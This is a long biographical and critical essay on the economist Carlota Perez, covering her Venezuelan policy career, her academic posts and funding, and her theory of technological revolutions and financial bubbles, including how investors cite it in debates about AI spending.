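# Carlota Perez: her career, her main works and how she came to comment on AI

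## Venezuela: oil research, government and the origin of her ideas

Carlota Perez (born Caracas, 1939) is a Venezuelan-British scholar of technological change. Her best-known book, *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), is about why new technologies often arrive with a financial bubble. Perez argues that each great cluster of technologies since the 1770s spread first through decades of speculation, then through a crash, and only later through a period in which more people could share the gains. Investors and journalists cite this sequence when they argue about spending on artificial intelligence, because it means AI can be important even if AI shares are in a bubble. *In the press*, a page of cuttings on her website, has dozens of examples from 2025 and 2026. One investment firm bases its worry about an AI bubble on her work, and the technology analyst Ben Thompson calls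 the 2002 book the definitive one on bubbles. Cuttings on an author's own site show how widely her work is cited but are poor evidence of whether her theory is right.

Perez belongs to neo-Schumpeterian economics, the school that follows the Austrian-American economist Joseph Schumpeter (1883–1950) in treating innovation as the main force of economic change. Mainstream economists mostly study how prices and incomes adjust until supply and demand balance, while neo-Schumpeterians are more interested in what keeps upsetting that balance, which they study through history. Pirela (1995), in *Innovación-producción en Venezuela*, describes most of them as working inductively, looking for regularities that could lead to a theory no one has yet completed.

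Two older ideas underlie her work. Creative destruction is Schumpeter's name for new products and methods driving out old firms, jobs and skills. A long wave is a supposed rise and fall in economic growth lasting about half a century. The Russian economist Nikolai Kondratieff (1892–1938) proposed the pattern, and Schumpeter tied it to bursts of innovation. Economists have never agreed that the waves exist. In *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (Lebdioui, 2025), Perez told the Oxford development scholar Amir Lebdioui that long-wave theorists leave the upswings and downswings unexplained, and that Schumpeter missed the part the state plays in the good years.

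That interview is also the fullest account of her early career, but it relies on her own memory of events half a century earlier. Lebdioui directs a research centre, and Perez sits on its advisory board. The introduction also repeats, in places almost word for word, the official profile on her website, Carlota Perez's *About*, so the two should count as one source. The main alternative is a biographical chapter by colleagues, Reinert and Sagalovsky's *Carlota Perez – Her Biography and the Origins of her Ideas* (2009), which closes a volume of essays in her honour. It is a tribute, and some of its details (her father playing blindfold chess, her mother surfing the web at ninety) almost certainly came from the family. Independent histories of Venezuelan technology policy are useful for the setting, but much less so for what Perez herself did.

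### From architecture to Paris

Reinert and Sagalovsky write that Perez's father was a successful civil engineer who worked out his own method of scheduling construction projects before the standard ones existed. The family expected all five children, including the three girls, to become engineers too. When Perez was eleven, her parents divorced and her mother took the children to Buenos Aires, where Venezuelan oil money was hard currency and paid for private schools.

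Perez studied architecture instead of engineering, but politics soon became her main concern. In her late teens she had wanted to be a missionary because she saw religion as the way to social justice. When religion disappointed her, she joined a revolutionary Marxist movement and stayed for about ten years. She told Lebdioui that she had been willing to give her life for its ideals, but did not name the organisation. Judging by her age, she joined near the fall of Venezuela's military dictatorship in 1958 and left near the end of the 1960s. That timing fits the account in Prospect's *Carlota Perez and the economics of hope* (2021), in which she recalls being "completely disappointed" by Moscow. The article notes that Soviet forces crushed the Prague Spring before she turned thirty.

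Perez also had a theoretical objection to Marxism. Marxists taught that the means of production determine the form of a society, but she could see that some countries with the same technology were democracies and others were despotisms. She still held this objection after she stopped being a Marxist. When Lebdioui asked her whether she is a technological determinist, she replied that a technology opens a range of possible outcomes, and that which one a country gets depends on a struggle between economic, social and political forces.

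In her early thirties Perez started over, deciding to study how social change comes about and who brings it about. She read economics, history, sociology, psychology and political science together, and earned a *licence*, the French first degree, in interdisciplinary social sciences from the University of Paris VII, with a focus on economics and technology. Carlota Perez's profile gives no dates for the degree, but her age suggests the early 1970s. After finding her subject in Caracas, she took a master's degree at San Francisco State University, where she worked out the first version of her theory.

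### Cheap oil and cheap microelectronics

In the mid-1970s Perez was involved in a postgraduate course on petroleum economics at the Central University of Venezuela. She belonged to a research team connected with Juan Pablo Pérez Alfonzo, the former oil minister and a driving force behind the founding of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, in 1960. The price of oil, which normally moved by cents, had just multiplied. The team thought it knew the immediate reason but suspected a structural cause behind it, and Perez got the job of finding it.

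She listed the main technologies that had come into use since cars replaced trains, horses and trams and electricity became basic to home life. She told Lebdioui that everything on the list ran on oil or electricity, or was made of synthetic petrochemical materials. Farming depended on oil too. Oil had been cheap for so long that manufacturers and households had come to rely on it, and nobody designed for higher prices. A price rise would therefore hurt nearly everyone at once.

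This led Perez to a second question, whether engineers and firms would start to develop different technologies if oil stayed expensive. Looking for candidates, she came across microelectronics, whose cost was falling while its uses multiplied. She concluded that cheap microelectronics would replace cheap oil as the driver of innovation. Inventors and investors had spent decades looking for profitable new uses for cheap energy and plastics, and they would now look for profitable new uses for cheap chips, even if oil remained in heavy use.

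Perez has told this story consistently. The introduction to a 2005 interview, strategy+business' *Carlota Perez*, describes her as a forecaster studying the effect of high oil prices who noticed that the most promising growth opportunities had to do with the microprocessor. Accepting a prize from Venezuela's petroleum engineers, Pérez (2022) said more grandly in *Modernizar la educación es una tarea insoslayable* that the world of plastics and the car would give way to the world of information and computers. The accounts differ only on her employer. The 2005 introduction says she worked for several Latin American governments, while in 2025 she spoke of a university team, though she may well have done both. All the accounts are retrospective, and the earliest publication she cites for the idea is a 1983 article, written when personal computers were already on sale. It is therefore hard to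 know how much of the "Eureka moment" dates from 1975.

Some of her details about the oil shock are inaccurate. She says the price rose from roughly $2 to $7.50 a barrel. The posted price of Arabian light crude, the usual benchmark, was about $3 at the start of October 1973, $5.12 later that month and $11.65 from January 1974. Her starting figure is closer to the price at the beginning of the decade, and her final figure is below the price at the end of the rise.

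She also says that the oil companies had "suggested" the increase because they needed it to make their investments in the North Sea and Alaska profitable. They had a motive, since they had found oil in both places by 1970 and it was expensive to produce. But in the Vienna talks of October 1973, the companies offered the Gulf producers a rise of around 15 per cent, while the producers wanted several times that. When the talks failed, the producers set the price on their own. The companies profited greatly from the shock, but the public course of the negotiations counts against her team's belief that they proposed it. Her argument about technology does not depend on this claim.

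The argument has weaknesses. Almost everything in a modern house would pass the survey's test of using oil or electricity or containing a synthetic, and electricity need not come from oil (Venezuela was building large hydroelectric works on the Caroní river at the time). The survey therefore established that the economy depended on cheap energy and materials in general, rather than on cheap oil specifically. Microelectronics also kept spreading after the oil price collapsed in 1986. The falling cost of chips seems to have mostly driven that spread, while expensive oil seems mainly to have drawn her attention to it. She still deserves credit for studying an energy crisis and identifying a technology outside the energy sector as the next source of growth.

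### Import substitution and the licence problem

Perez wanted to be a civil servant and work on development under the new conditions, and it did not occur to her to become an academic. Her first civil service post was at Venezuela's Institute of Foreign Trade, where she worked on international technology transfer from 1975 to 1977. For Venezuelan manufacturers, this mostly meant contracts to obtain foreign know-how.

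Those contracts mattered because of import substitution, the development policy of most of Latin America after the Second World War. Raúl Prebisch, who headed the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America, argued in 1950 that countries which export raw materials and import manufactures lose out as the price of raw materials falls relative to that of manufactures. The remedy was to make the manufactures at home, protected by high tariffs. A country would start by assembling consumer goods from imported parts, then make the parts, and eventually the machines. Venezuela's industrial output grew by 13 per cent a year in the 1950s and 7.3 per cent a year in the 1960s, according to Mercado's calculations in *Las distorsiones del triángulo de Sábato* (2023), a history of the country's science and technology policy.

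Local firms typically licensed a foreign brand and process under contracts that limited what they could do with them. Perez told Lebdioui that very few protected firms outside oil innovated, because these contracts prohibited it, "among other reasons". Such firms learned to run a production line but not how to redesign it. Mercado similarly distinguishes between acquiring production capacity, which means equipment, and acquiring technological capacity, which means knowledge.

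Mercado also gives the other reasons why few firms innovated. Tariffs were so high and indiscriminate that firms made good profits without improving anything, and many owners were reluctant to take the risk. Even if a ministry had struck out every restrictive clause, few firms might still have innovated. Mercado also thinks the critics of technology transfer had posed a partly false problem, because later studies found innovation in Latin American factories. Most of it consisted of small improvements, but in some industries these added up to real competence. Pirela reports that 42 per cent of Venezuelan chemical firms had at least a small formal research unit, although their joint research with universities produced little. Perez's "very few" therefore seems too sweeping for chemicals, at least by 1988, when Pirela and colleagues surveyed the industry. It is a fair description of the rest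 of Venezuelan manufacturing, which Pirela describes as small, scattered over too many products and reliant on mature technology.

### The ministry and FINTEC

From 1980 to 1983 Perez was the founding Director of Technological Development in Venezuela's industry ministry. Sources differ on the ministry's name. The profile on Carlota Perez's website and Lebdioui both call it the Ministry of Industry, but a biographical note reproduced on the website's *Interviews and Podcasts* page calls it the Ministry of Development. The profile's list of her government clients also includes a "Ministry of the Development" and no ministry of industry. The difference probably comes from translation, because Venezuela's industry ministry was the Ministerio de Fomento, and *fomento* means promotion or development. "Development" would then be the formal title and "Industry" a description of what the ministry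 did. A document held by UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, records that the government placed its commission for small industry under Fomento in 1959, and Mercado writes that the same ministry proposed a council for industrial research in the early 1960s. This evidence of Fomento's role predates her appointment, but nothing suggests that two different ministries employed her.

Her directorate was filling a gap. Venezuela's national research council, Conicit, dated from 1969, but the scientists who ran it expected basic research to turn into technology by itself. According to Mercado, by the start of the 1980s the government had links with the state companies but hardly any with other producers. The oil money of the 1970s had gone into heavy industries that used a lot of energy and materials, just as microelectronics was taking off. Mercado makes this last point in Perez's vocabulary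 and cites her for it, so it shows her influence in Venezuela but doesn't independently support her view.

During Perez's years at the ministry, output shrank and foreign debt grew. She remembers this as the moment when "the Washington Consensus was about to hit us", but she seems to have merged two separate crises. The term, a label for programmes of free trade and privatisation, dates from 1989, six years after she left. According to Pirela, that was also the year Venezuela began its first consistent attempt to expose industry to foreign competition.

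Her best-known work there was setting up a venture capital fund, FINTEC (Fundación para el Financiamiento Tecnológico, or Foundation for Technological Financing). A venture capital fund buys shares in young firms and accepts that many of its investments will fail, whereas a bank lends against security and expects repayment on schedule. Someone designing electronic equipment in Caracas had little to offer a bank as security, and Pirela describes Latin American banks as far removed from financing productive investment. strategy+business says the fund was meant to support local innovation with the new digital technologies and counts it among the first sponsored by any government. In her profile, Perez claims only that it was the first in Venezuela.

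FINTEC was an attempt to act on the conclusion of the oil research. Foreign firms owned the designs in mature industries, and the contracts kept them closed. But designs in microelectronics were still changing quickly, and a newcomer with some money might enter the industry without a licence. Perez has since described her thinking in those years as a search for a partial escape from technological dependency through early entry into new technologies.

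Perez told Lebdioui that she and her team "achieved incredible things" at the ministry, but neither the interview nor the profile names a firm that FINTEC financed, a sum it invested or a product that resulted. The nearest thing to independent evidence is Pirela's account from 1995, which is discouraging. It describes a small group of Venezuelan entrepreneurs who saw the opportunity in microelectronics in the late 1970s but never grew enough. They ended up buying in technology and making small adaptations for particular customers, while struggling to defend their home market. The fund existed to help people like them. Some of them may have received its money and benefited, but FINTEC did not produce a Venezuelan electronics industry.

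Perez left the ministry in 1983 for a research fellowship at the University of Sussex, but she kept working with Venezuelan institutions. In the early 1990s she advised INTEVEP, the research arm of the national oil company, Petróleos de Venezuela. Her profile gives no details of her advice. The government had created INTEVEP in 1976, the year it nationalised the oil industry, because the foreign companies had adapted technology in Venezuela but done their research elsewhere. By the mid-1990s, on Pirela's figures, INTEVEP employed more than 600 full-time researchers, and the oil and petrochemical industry was the main customer of every other research centre in the country. Unlike the licensed assemblers Perez had dealt with at the ministry, INTEVEP was a Venezuelan organisation that did its own research, and it worked in the industry whose decline as the centre of innovation she had predicted.

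## Sussex, Cambridge, Tallinn, LSE and UCL: posts and honours

Perez was in her forties when she took up academic research in Europe. Her profile lists only honorary doctorates, two in all, and most of her posts have been honorary, visiting or adjunct. Such posts bring a title, colleagues and sometimes students, but often little or no salary, so consultancy and outside funding have probably mattered more to her than to most professors.

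### San Francisco and Sussex

Perez first formulated her theory at San Francisco State University. Her master's from there seems to date from 1985, two years after she published an early version of it in the journal *Futures*. She told Lebdioui that she did postgraduate work to develop what she had found in the oil research, so she had probably done most of the thinking by 1983 and finished the degree later.

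That same year she began a research fellowship at the Science Policy Research Unit (SPRU) at the University of Sussex. The British economist Christopher Freeman (1921–2010) had founded SPRU in 1966 to study how firms and governments produce new technology, a subject most economists then left to engineers. Freeman had drafted the OECD's first manual on measuring research and development. SPRU's researchers went into firms to find out why innovations succeed or fail. In their best-known project, SAPPHO, they paired successful innovations in chemicals and scientific instruments with failed ones. The clearest difference was that the successful firms understood their users' needs better.

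Freeman was also interested in long waves, and in 1982 he published a book on them with two SPRU colleagues. He knew in detail how particular industries had developed, and his institute had many people who could test a claim against cases. Perez brought a conjecture about whole economies and five or six years' experience of technology policy in a country that bought most of its technology abroad.

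She told Lebdioui that working with Freeman, whom she later married, helped her understand why change comes in revolutions. Her explanation starts from the technological trajectory, an idea the Italian economist Giovanni Dosi set out in 1982. Engineers improve a technology along a fairly predictable path, and in time the improvements get smaller. Perez argues that the industries of one technological revolution reach this stage at about the same time. Productivity stalls, markets fill up and profits come under pressure, so firms start searching for something radically different. In Caracas she had noticed that microelectronics was taking over from oil, and at Sussex she found a reason for the timing. The explanation is incomplete, because cars, plastics and household appliances did not all start together, and she does not tell Lebdioui why they should have matured together.

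Freeman learned from her too, and took up her concept of the techno-economic paradigm. This is the best-practice model for using a technological revolution, and in time it becomes common sense for firms and institutions. One chapter of his book *The Economics of Hope* (1992) is titled "A Green Techno-Economic Paradigm for the World Economy".

According to her profile, Perez worked at the Central University of Venezuela while keeping up links with European universities, including visits to Sussex's Institute of Development Studies and a United Nations University institute in Maastricht. The Sussex fellowship eventually became an honorary professorship, which she still holds. The World Academy of Art and Science's page for her, *Carlota Perez*, instead lists her as an "Honorary Research Fellow" at Sussex, perhaps because the entry is old.

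### Cambridge and Tallinn

In 2002, the year her best-known book came out, Perez joined the Cambridge Endowment for Research in Finance (CERF) at the university's Judge Business School. She stayed until 2014. Her profile lists her as a senior researcher there, while *Carlota Perez*, a biography on the P2P Foundation's website, lists her as a "Research Affiliate". None of the biographies mentions regular teaching.

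CERF's founder, William Janeway, had a Cambridge doctorate in economics and had made his career as a venture capitalist at the New York firm Warburg Pincus. Perez's work had an obvious appeal for him, because she argues that speculative investors are useful in the early decades of a technological revolution, when they fund experiments that a cautious lender would refuse. She had reached this view in the late 1990s, during the boom in internet shares, before she came to Cambridge. Cambridge gave her a base among people who studied finance, which she had not had at SPRU. Her profile lists Warburg Pincus among the companies she has advised or lectured to.

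Since 2007, Perez has taught a postgraduate course at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia, as part of a master's programme in technology governance, meaning how public institutions steer and adapt to new technology. Her department is named after Ragnar Nurkse, an Estonian-born economist who studied why poor countries stay poor. A biography on the World Economic Forum's site, *Carlota Perez*, lists her as a full professor at Tallinn, but her own profile now lists her as an adjunct professor. She has also worked for Estonia's economy ministry and its state development fund.

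In 2000 Perez helped the Norwegian economist Erik Reinert, later a professor at Tallinn, to found the Other Canon, a group of economists outside the mainstream. Its members think economics went wrong when it made exchange its central subject. They want to revive an older tradition of studying what a country produces and how it learns to produce better things. These ideas were familiar to Perez, since Raúl Prebisch's case for import substitution had also started from the claim that some products make a country richer than others. In 2009 Tallinn and the Other Canon Foundation reissued a 1986 paper she wrote in Spanish about the new technologies in their working paper series.

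### The LSE professorship

Perez spoke at the London School of Economics (LSE) before she taught there, giving a talk in its Ralph Miliband series while she was at Cambridge. According to The Lecture List's notice, *Full Globalisation as a Positive-Sum Game*, she argued that information technology, environmental pressure and a new division of labour between countries could together bring about a global "golden age", her term for a period of strong and widely shared growth.

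She then became a Centennial Professor, a title the LSE gives to distinguished visitors. The economist Thomas Piketty received the same title in 2015, and Research Professional News' *Bestselling economist joins LSE* (2015) describes his job as collaborating on research and teaching postgraduates part-time. LSE's *British Petroleum (BP) Centennial Professor Scheme* limits the BP-funded version of the post to a year. Perez held her post for longer, so it was probably not the BP-funded one.

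Her profile dates her LSE professorship to 2015–18, while other accounts give 2013–16. LSE's course guides support the earlier start. *Technical Change, Paradigm Shifts and Global Development*, the 2015/16 guide to her master's course, names her as the teacher responsible and includes a comment that the course "was launched two years ago". The previous year's guide records that 14 students took it in 2013/14. This fits the P2P Foundation biography, which describes her as a senior visiting scholar at LSE and "Centennial Professor from Oct 2013". But the guides do not give her title, so she could have taught the first year or two as a visiting scholar.

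The end date is less certain. LSE's *Lecture and Seminar Timetable* (2016) still lists the course for 2016/17, but without a teacher's name. *Carlota Perez*, a 2017 speaker's biography from the Lisbon business school ISEG, still calls her Centennial Professor, but such biographies are often out of date. She most likely started in October 2013, and she left some time between 2016 and 2018.

The course ran for one term in the Department of International Development, with 15 hours of lectures and 20 of seminars. Perez taught nearly all of it herself, with guest sessions by Mary Kaldor, who studies war and global governance, and the economist Robin Murray. Students wrote a 2,500-word essay and gave a presentation during a two-day seminar in the summer. Of the first 14 students, three earned a distinction, six a merit and five a pass. Those who answered the course survey rated their satisfaction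 at 1.4, where 1 was the best score, but some found the lectures dense and the reading list overwhelming, so the teaching team cut some material from the lectures.

The course dealt mainly with the "window of opportunity", a period when a technology is open enough for poorer countries to enter and catch up, and gave little space to finance. Perez taught that these windows move, so a strategy that fails in one decade may work in another. She had faced this problem at the ministry in Caracas. Five of the 17 items on the 2015/16 reading list are by her, one of them with a co-author.

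### UCL and the European Commission

Perez has been an honorary professor at University College London's Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose since the economist Mariana Mazzucato founded it in 2017. Mazzucato is known for arguing that governments paid for much of the risky early research behind modern technology, and that they should set the direction of innovation as well as fund it. The two already knew each other's work well. In July 2014 Perez responded to Andy Haldane of the Bank of England as a commentator at a London conference on "mission-oriented" finance, a phrase closely associated with Mazzucato. Mazzucato had come to UCL from SPRU, and Rainer Kattel, one of Perez's colleagues at Tallinn, became the institute's deputy director.

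At UCL Perez does research, lectures to master's students in public administration and sits on the institute's advisory board. She also advises a development programme at London's School of Oriental and African Studies. She listed UCL as her affiliation when she gave the inaugural lecture of an Oxford seminar series on Latin America in October 2020, according to Oxford Talks' *Carlota Pérez*. Her research has moved closer to Mazzucato's over the same years. Since the 2010s she has mainly studied what governments did to bring about earlier golden ages.

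In 2015 she had a chance to apply this in Brussels, as chair of a European Commission expert group on green growth and jobs. The group was set up under Horizon 2020, the EU's research funding programme for 2014–20. Such groups write recommendations but have no power over budgets or laws. Perez thinks environmental policy should give direction to all innovation, but she does not see green technologies as a technological revolution of their own. She told Lebdioui that expertise in solar power does not make someone an expert in wind, whereas skills in chips, software and the internet reinforce one another. She therefore thinks firms will not invest heavily in green technology unprompted, so governments have to make it the more profitable choice.

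Part of this comes from Freeman. When *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned that economic growth would run up against the planet's limits, he replied that the kind of growth and how its benefits were shared mattered more than its speed. Perez still uses his reply against supporters of "degrowth", who want rich countries to produce less. She does not seem to think the EU followed her advice very far. When asked in 2025 about recent green industrial policy, she said it was "of course" not ambitious enough and called the EU's Green Deal one of several "isolated patches" on an old framework.

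### Anthemis

The investment firm Anthemis, which backs young financial technology companies, is paying for the book Perez is now writing. She spoke at one of its events in 2013, and by 2021 she was its "Academic in Residence", according to the biography *Carlota Perez* from ENAP, Brazil's school of public administration. The book, a sequel to *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, is about the part that governments, business and civil society play in spreading the benefits of each technological revolution. Her World Economic Forum biography, written while she was at the LSE or soon after, gives its title as *Beyond the Technological Revolution*. By October 2025 the title was *The Social Shaping of Technological Revolutions*, and she was still working on it.

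This is a conflict of interest, at least formally, because Perez writes about when speculative finance helps or harms society, and her sponsor makes its money by investing in start-ups. Her profile names the sponsor but gives no sum or terms. Lebdioui's introduction closely follows the profile's sentence about the sequel but omits the sponsor, so readers of the interview would not learn of it.

There is little sign that the money has made her kinder to finance. In the same interview she called finance "a global casino" and said the state must take the lead again. If the funding has any influence, it more likely affects her optimism. Investors in new technology benefit when a respected historian says that the best decades may still be ahead, even if she adds that governments have to act first. But she held that view before Anthemis supported her, so the firm may have chosen a scholar it already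 agreed with. Anthemis is also only one of her connections with investors, as her client list includes Baillie Gifford, Balderton Capital and Warburg Pincus.

### Honours

The fullest scholarly tribute to Perez is a festschrift, a book that colleagues write in a scholar's honour. *Techno-Economic Paradigms*, edited by Drechsler, Kattel and Reinert (2009), has 20 chapters on subjects as varied as nanotechnology, Mexican innovation policy and venture capital. Contributors include Dosi, Richard Nelson, who co-founded modern evolutionary economics, and Bengt-Åke Lundvall, who helped develop the idea of national innovation systems. It was also a book by friends, since all three editors taught at Tallinn, it appeared in an Other Canon series, and both Freeman and Janeway contributed. The book is good evidence that leading neo-Schumpeterians took her seriously, but little evidence of her standing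 with mainstream economists.

In 2012 the International N. D. Kondratieff Foundation, a Russian body that promotes research on long waves, gave her its Silver Kondratieff Medal, which her profile does not list.

Utrecht University awarded Perez an honorary doctorate in 2021, and the Central University of Venezuela awarded her one in 2025. The Utrecht degree is the more independent of the two, because she has lectured there but lists no post. She had studied the oil shock at the Venezuelan university half a century before it honoured her.

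In 2022, the Venezuelan Society of Petroleum Engineers gave Perez its José Ferrer Prize for academic merit, and the World Agility Forum, a management organisation, gave her a lifetime achievement award.

In 2020 Forbes included Perez among five economists "redefining everything", and Prospect put her on its list of the world's top 50 thinkers. Journalists choose the names on such lists and do not assess the research as a university committee would. Both lists came out in the first year of the pandemic, when governments were spending on a scale that made her case for an active state topical.

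## Her main works and how they were received

Perez took about twenty years to develop the theory that investors now cite. Her papers of the 1980s are about technology and institutions and have little on finance, which she added in her 2002 book. Since then she has written mostly about what governments need to do after the crash.

### The papers of the 1980s

In her 1983 article "Structural Change and Assimilation of New Technologies", published in the journal *Futures*, Perez attributed the depressions at the bottom of each long wave to a mismatch between new technologies and old institutions. Competition forces firms to adopt a new technology fairly quickly, while laws, schools and ministries stay organised for the previous one, and growth remains weak until they change. She also sorted industries by their role. "Motive" branches make the cheap key input, "carrier" branches use it most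 intensively and lead growth, and "induced" branches grow up around them. In the age of mass production, oil would be a motive branch, car-making a carrier and roadside motels an induced one.

Perez applied the idea to poor countries in *Microelectronics, Long Waves and Structural Change* (1985), published in *World Development*. Many of these countries were struggling with debt, and electronics seemed to be making it harder for them to catch up with rich ones. She argued that the crisis gave them more room to act, because nobody had yet settled the institutions for the next period of growth. She now used the term "techno-economic paradigm" for the governing model of an age, which she had called a "technological style" in 1983. Under the old paradigm, an efficient firm used cheap energy to make long runs of identical goods, while under the new one it would use information to save energy and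 materials and to vary its products. She warned readers that the lack of statistics was "fully intentional", since she wanted to open up new thinking rather than prove a case.

Some of her early forecasts were good. *The New Technologies* (Perez, 1986), a paper in Spanish, described the efficient firm of the future as an integrated network that adjusts production to demand "on line". The editors who later published it in English called it an outline of the paradigm we now live in. They were her colleagues at Tallinn and the Other Canon, but her description does fit a modern retailer's supply chain. Japanese manufacturers were already working in a similar way, which made the forecast somewhat easier.

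Perez then published two chapters in the same 1988 volume. *Structural Crises of Adjustment*, written with Christopher Freeman, ranks innovations by how far their effects reach. An incremental innovation improves an existing product, and a radical one breaks with what came before. A new technology system links several radical innovations, and a change of paradigm affects nearly every industry. Each paradigm depends on a "key factor", an input that is cheap and rapidly getting cheaper, seems almost unlimited in supply, and has uses throughout the economy. Oil once met these conditions, and chips meet them now. Freeman and Perez stated that they did not assume a fixed period between crises.

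The other chapter, *Catching Up in Technology* (1988), which Perez wrote with the Belgian economist Luc Soete, introduced the idea of the window of opportunity. A country entering an industry has to pay for plant, knowledge and experience. In a mature industry the plant is expensive and the established firms have decades of practice. When the technology is new, plants are small and nobody has much experience, so a country with enough scientists and engineers can enter. This gave a theoretical basis to the early entry that Perez had tried to finance in Caracas. In 2001 she extended the argument from single technologies to whole revolutions. In 2025 she told Lebdioui that some window is open almost all the time, but that countries reach the front rank only when one revolution is maturing and the next is taking shape. Her examples were the United States and Germany in the late nineteenth century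 and China today.

### Finance and the 2002 book

The early papers left open who pays for a new technology while most firms are still committed to the old one. Perez gave her answer in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. She distinguishes production capital, money committed to making particular goods and services, from financial capital, money invested wherever it can make quick gains. A car company knows about cars and owns car factories, so it prefers to improve cars, whereas a financier can sell shares in the company and invest in something else.

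The book covers five technological revolutions. The table follows the updated version in Perez and Tamsin Murray Leach's *Technological Revolutions* (2022), which revises a 2021 paper they wrote at UCL.

| Revolution | Start | Main industries | New infrastructure | Best practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1771, Britain | Mechanised cotton, wrought iron, machinery | Canals, turnpike roads, better water wheels | Factories, division of labour |
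| Steam and railways | 1829, Britain | Steam engines, coal, iron | Railways, telegraph, universal post | Industrial cities, national markets, standard parts |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1875, United States and Germany | Cheap steel, heavy chemicals, electrical equipment | Steel steamships, worldwide railways and telegraph | Giant plants, vertical integration |
| Oil, the car and mass production | 1908, United States | Cars, oil, petrochemicals, home appliances | Highways, airports, universal electricity | Standard products, mass markets |
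| Information and telecommunications | 1971, United States | Chips, computers, software | Digital telecommunications, the internet | Flexible networks, market niches |

Perez calls the spread of each revolution through the economy and society a "great surge of development". She divides each surge into two periods of two phases each, with a difficult interval between the periods.

Installation comes first and is led by financial capital. In its opening phase, irruption, new technologies appear while the old industries are stagnating, and investors with idle money begin to fund the new technologies. In the frenzy that follows, investors put in so much money that share prices no longer reflect profits. Old industries have to modernise or fail, many people lose their jobs, and inequality grows. The frenzy ends in a crash.

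The turning point is the interval after the crash, usually a recession, when governments may rebuild institutions to suit the new technologies. If they do, production capital takes over from finance and deployment begins. Its first phase is synergy, when growth is strong and more people share in it. Maturity follows when markets fill up and further improvements earn less and less. Investors then look for something new, and the cycle starts again.

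The frenzy also leaves infrastructure behind. In *The Financial Crisis and the Future of Innovation* (2011) she wrote that the Nasdaq crash of 2000 permanently wiped out half the inflated value of technology shares, but that the boom had paid for enough fibre-optic cable to connect the world.

She also used the model to answer an objection to Schumpeter. In 1940 the economist Simon Kuznets asked why entrepreneurial talent should arrive in bunches. In her chapter *Finance and Technical Change* (2004), she argues that it doesn't have to. An established paradigm shuts out ideas that don't fit it, and when its own opportunities run out, financiers start funding outsiders in large numbers. This explanation of the bunching is plausible, and it adds to the work of Schumpeter, who had treated reckless banking as an accident and left it out of his theory.

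### Mass production and information technology

Perez dates the age of mass production from 1908, the year of Ford's Model T. The moving assembly line followed in 1913 and brought car prices down. In the 1920s investors crowded into high-technology shares, until the crash of 1929 ended the installation period. The turning point ran through the depression and the Second World War. In those years governments created much of what deployment required, including Roosevelt's New Deal, the welfare state and the Bretton Woods system of international finance.

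Perez dates the golden age that followed from 1950 to 1973. Mass production needed huge numbers of customers, and strong unions, welfare and home ownership turned workers into customers. Suburban homes also created a need for cars and appliances. Perez told Lebdioui that the state gave technology two directions in these years, suburbanisation and the Cold War. The Cold War produced the main innovations behind the next revolution. By the 1970s the mass-production industries had matured, which led to stagnation with inflation.

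The information age begins in 1971 with the microprocessor. Its installation period sped up in the mid-1990s, when the American government handed the internet to private business, and reached a frenzy between 1997 and 2000. A second bubble, in housing and credit, followed the Nasdaq crash and burst in 2008. In *The Double Bubble at the Turn of the Century* (2009), Perez argued that the two bubbles together were the equivalent of 1929. New opportunities had drawn investors into internet shares, and easy credit had then led them into the bubble of 2004–07. In her view, no golden age has followed, and the world is still at the turning point.

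### The state and "smart green" growth

Perez had always said that institutions must change, and in the 2010s she began to say how. In *Capitalism, Technology and a Green Global Golden Age* (2016), she argued that the world was at a stage equivalent to the 1930s and 1940s. She proposed green growth as the new suburbanisation, a shared direction that would let investors anticipate demand. Governments would "tilt the playing field" towards it with taxes, subsidies and regulation.

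Her best evidence is about energy prices. During the post-war boom, the price of fuel and electricity in the United States fell while other prices rose, so manufacturers replaced expensive workers with machines that ran on cheap energy. *Transitioning to Smart Green Growth* (2019) cites figures from 1974 for aluminium, paper, steel, cement and oil refining, which together used 60 per cent of American industrial energy. Each industry could have cut its energy use by between 10 and 60 per cent with technology already available, but firms had not done so because energy was "too cheap to worry about". This supports her view that prices steer innovation and that governments can influence prices. It is weaker support for a green golden age, since saving energy in a cement works does not create a mass market in the way that suburban housing did.

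Perez thinks the market could come from a different idea of the good life, with more services and fewer disposable goods. She proposes renting out durable refrigerators and washing machines instead of selling ones that soon break, which would create jobs in maintenance and recycling. Information technology would help by turning products into services, as it has done with music and film, though she accepts that the technology itself harms the environment.

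In 2025, Perez gave Lebdioui three tests for a technological revolution to explain why she does not count green technology as the sixth. A revolution must raise productivity and cut costs across the whole economy. Its technologies and skills must reinforce one another, so that knowing about one helps with the rest. It must also provide a new infrastructure that enlarges markets and makes them easier to reach. In her view, wind and solar power fail the second test. Lema and Perez's *The Green Transformation as a New Direction for Techno-Economic Development*, a 2024 working paper that became a handbook chapter in 2025, describes the green transformation as a change of direction that depends more on politics than on technology. It adds that information technology could speed up the change and help poorer countries catch up.

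Carlota Perez has not yet published the book that is to bring all this together. In early December 2026, the *Research Project* page on her website still described *The Social Shaping of Technological Revolutions*, which is about how the state helps to bring golden ages about, as her current book project. She has already outlined the argument to Lebdioui. Before each golden age, she says, the leading countries did three things. First, they gave innovation a direction and built a civil service able to manage it. Second, they restrained monopolies, got finance to invest in production again, and kept enough peace abroad and agreement among the elites at home. Third, they reversed the growth of inequality by spending on welfare, education, health and infrastructure. This argument would fill the largest gap in the 2002 book, which explains why the boom ends much better than it explains how the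 good years begin. It will also need detailed evidence, because the list is so broad that most successful governments could be said to have done some of it.

### Reviews and readers

In his preface to the 2002 book, Freeman credited Perez with naming the "techno-economic paradigm" in the early 1980s and said she had filled an important gap left by Schumpeter's other followers, who had neglected finance. He was well qualified to judge but hardly neutral. Janeway, the founder of CERF at Cambridge, called the book a "road map to relevance" for scholars and investors who had survived the internet crash. Both texts are on Perez's *Academic Reviews* page, which mixes endorsements with published reviews.

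The published reviews are more varied. Richard Nelson called the book fascinating. In *Foreign Affairs*, the economist Richard Cooper described it as a "broad-sweep 'think piece'", which could be praise or a polite reservation. Douglas Puffert, in *The Journal of Economic History*, found its ideas provocative but wrote, "I remain a skeptic", a sentence Perez includes on her own website.

The book's standing has since risen. In 2022 Barry Eichengreen, a leading historian of financial crises, chose it for *Foreign Affairs*' list of books of the century. The selection was his own, although Lebdioui attributes it to the journal. His selection is still the best evidence that Perez's reputation extends beyond neo-Schumpeterians and investors, because he belongs to neither group.

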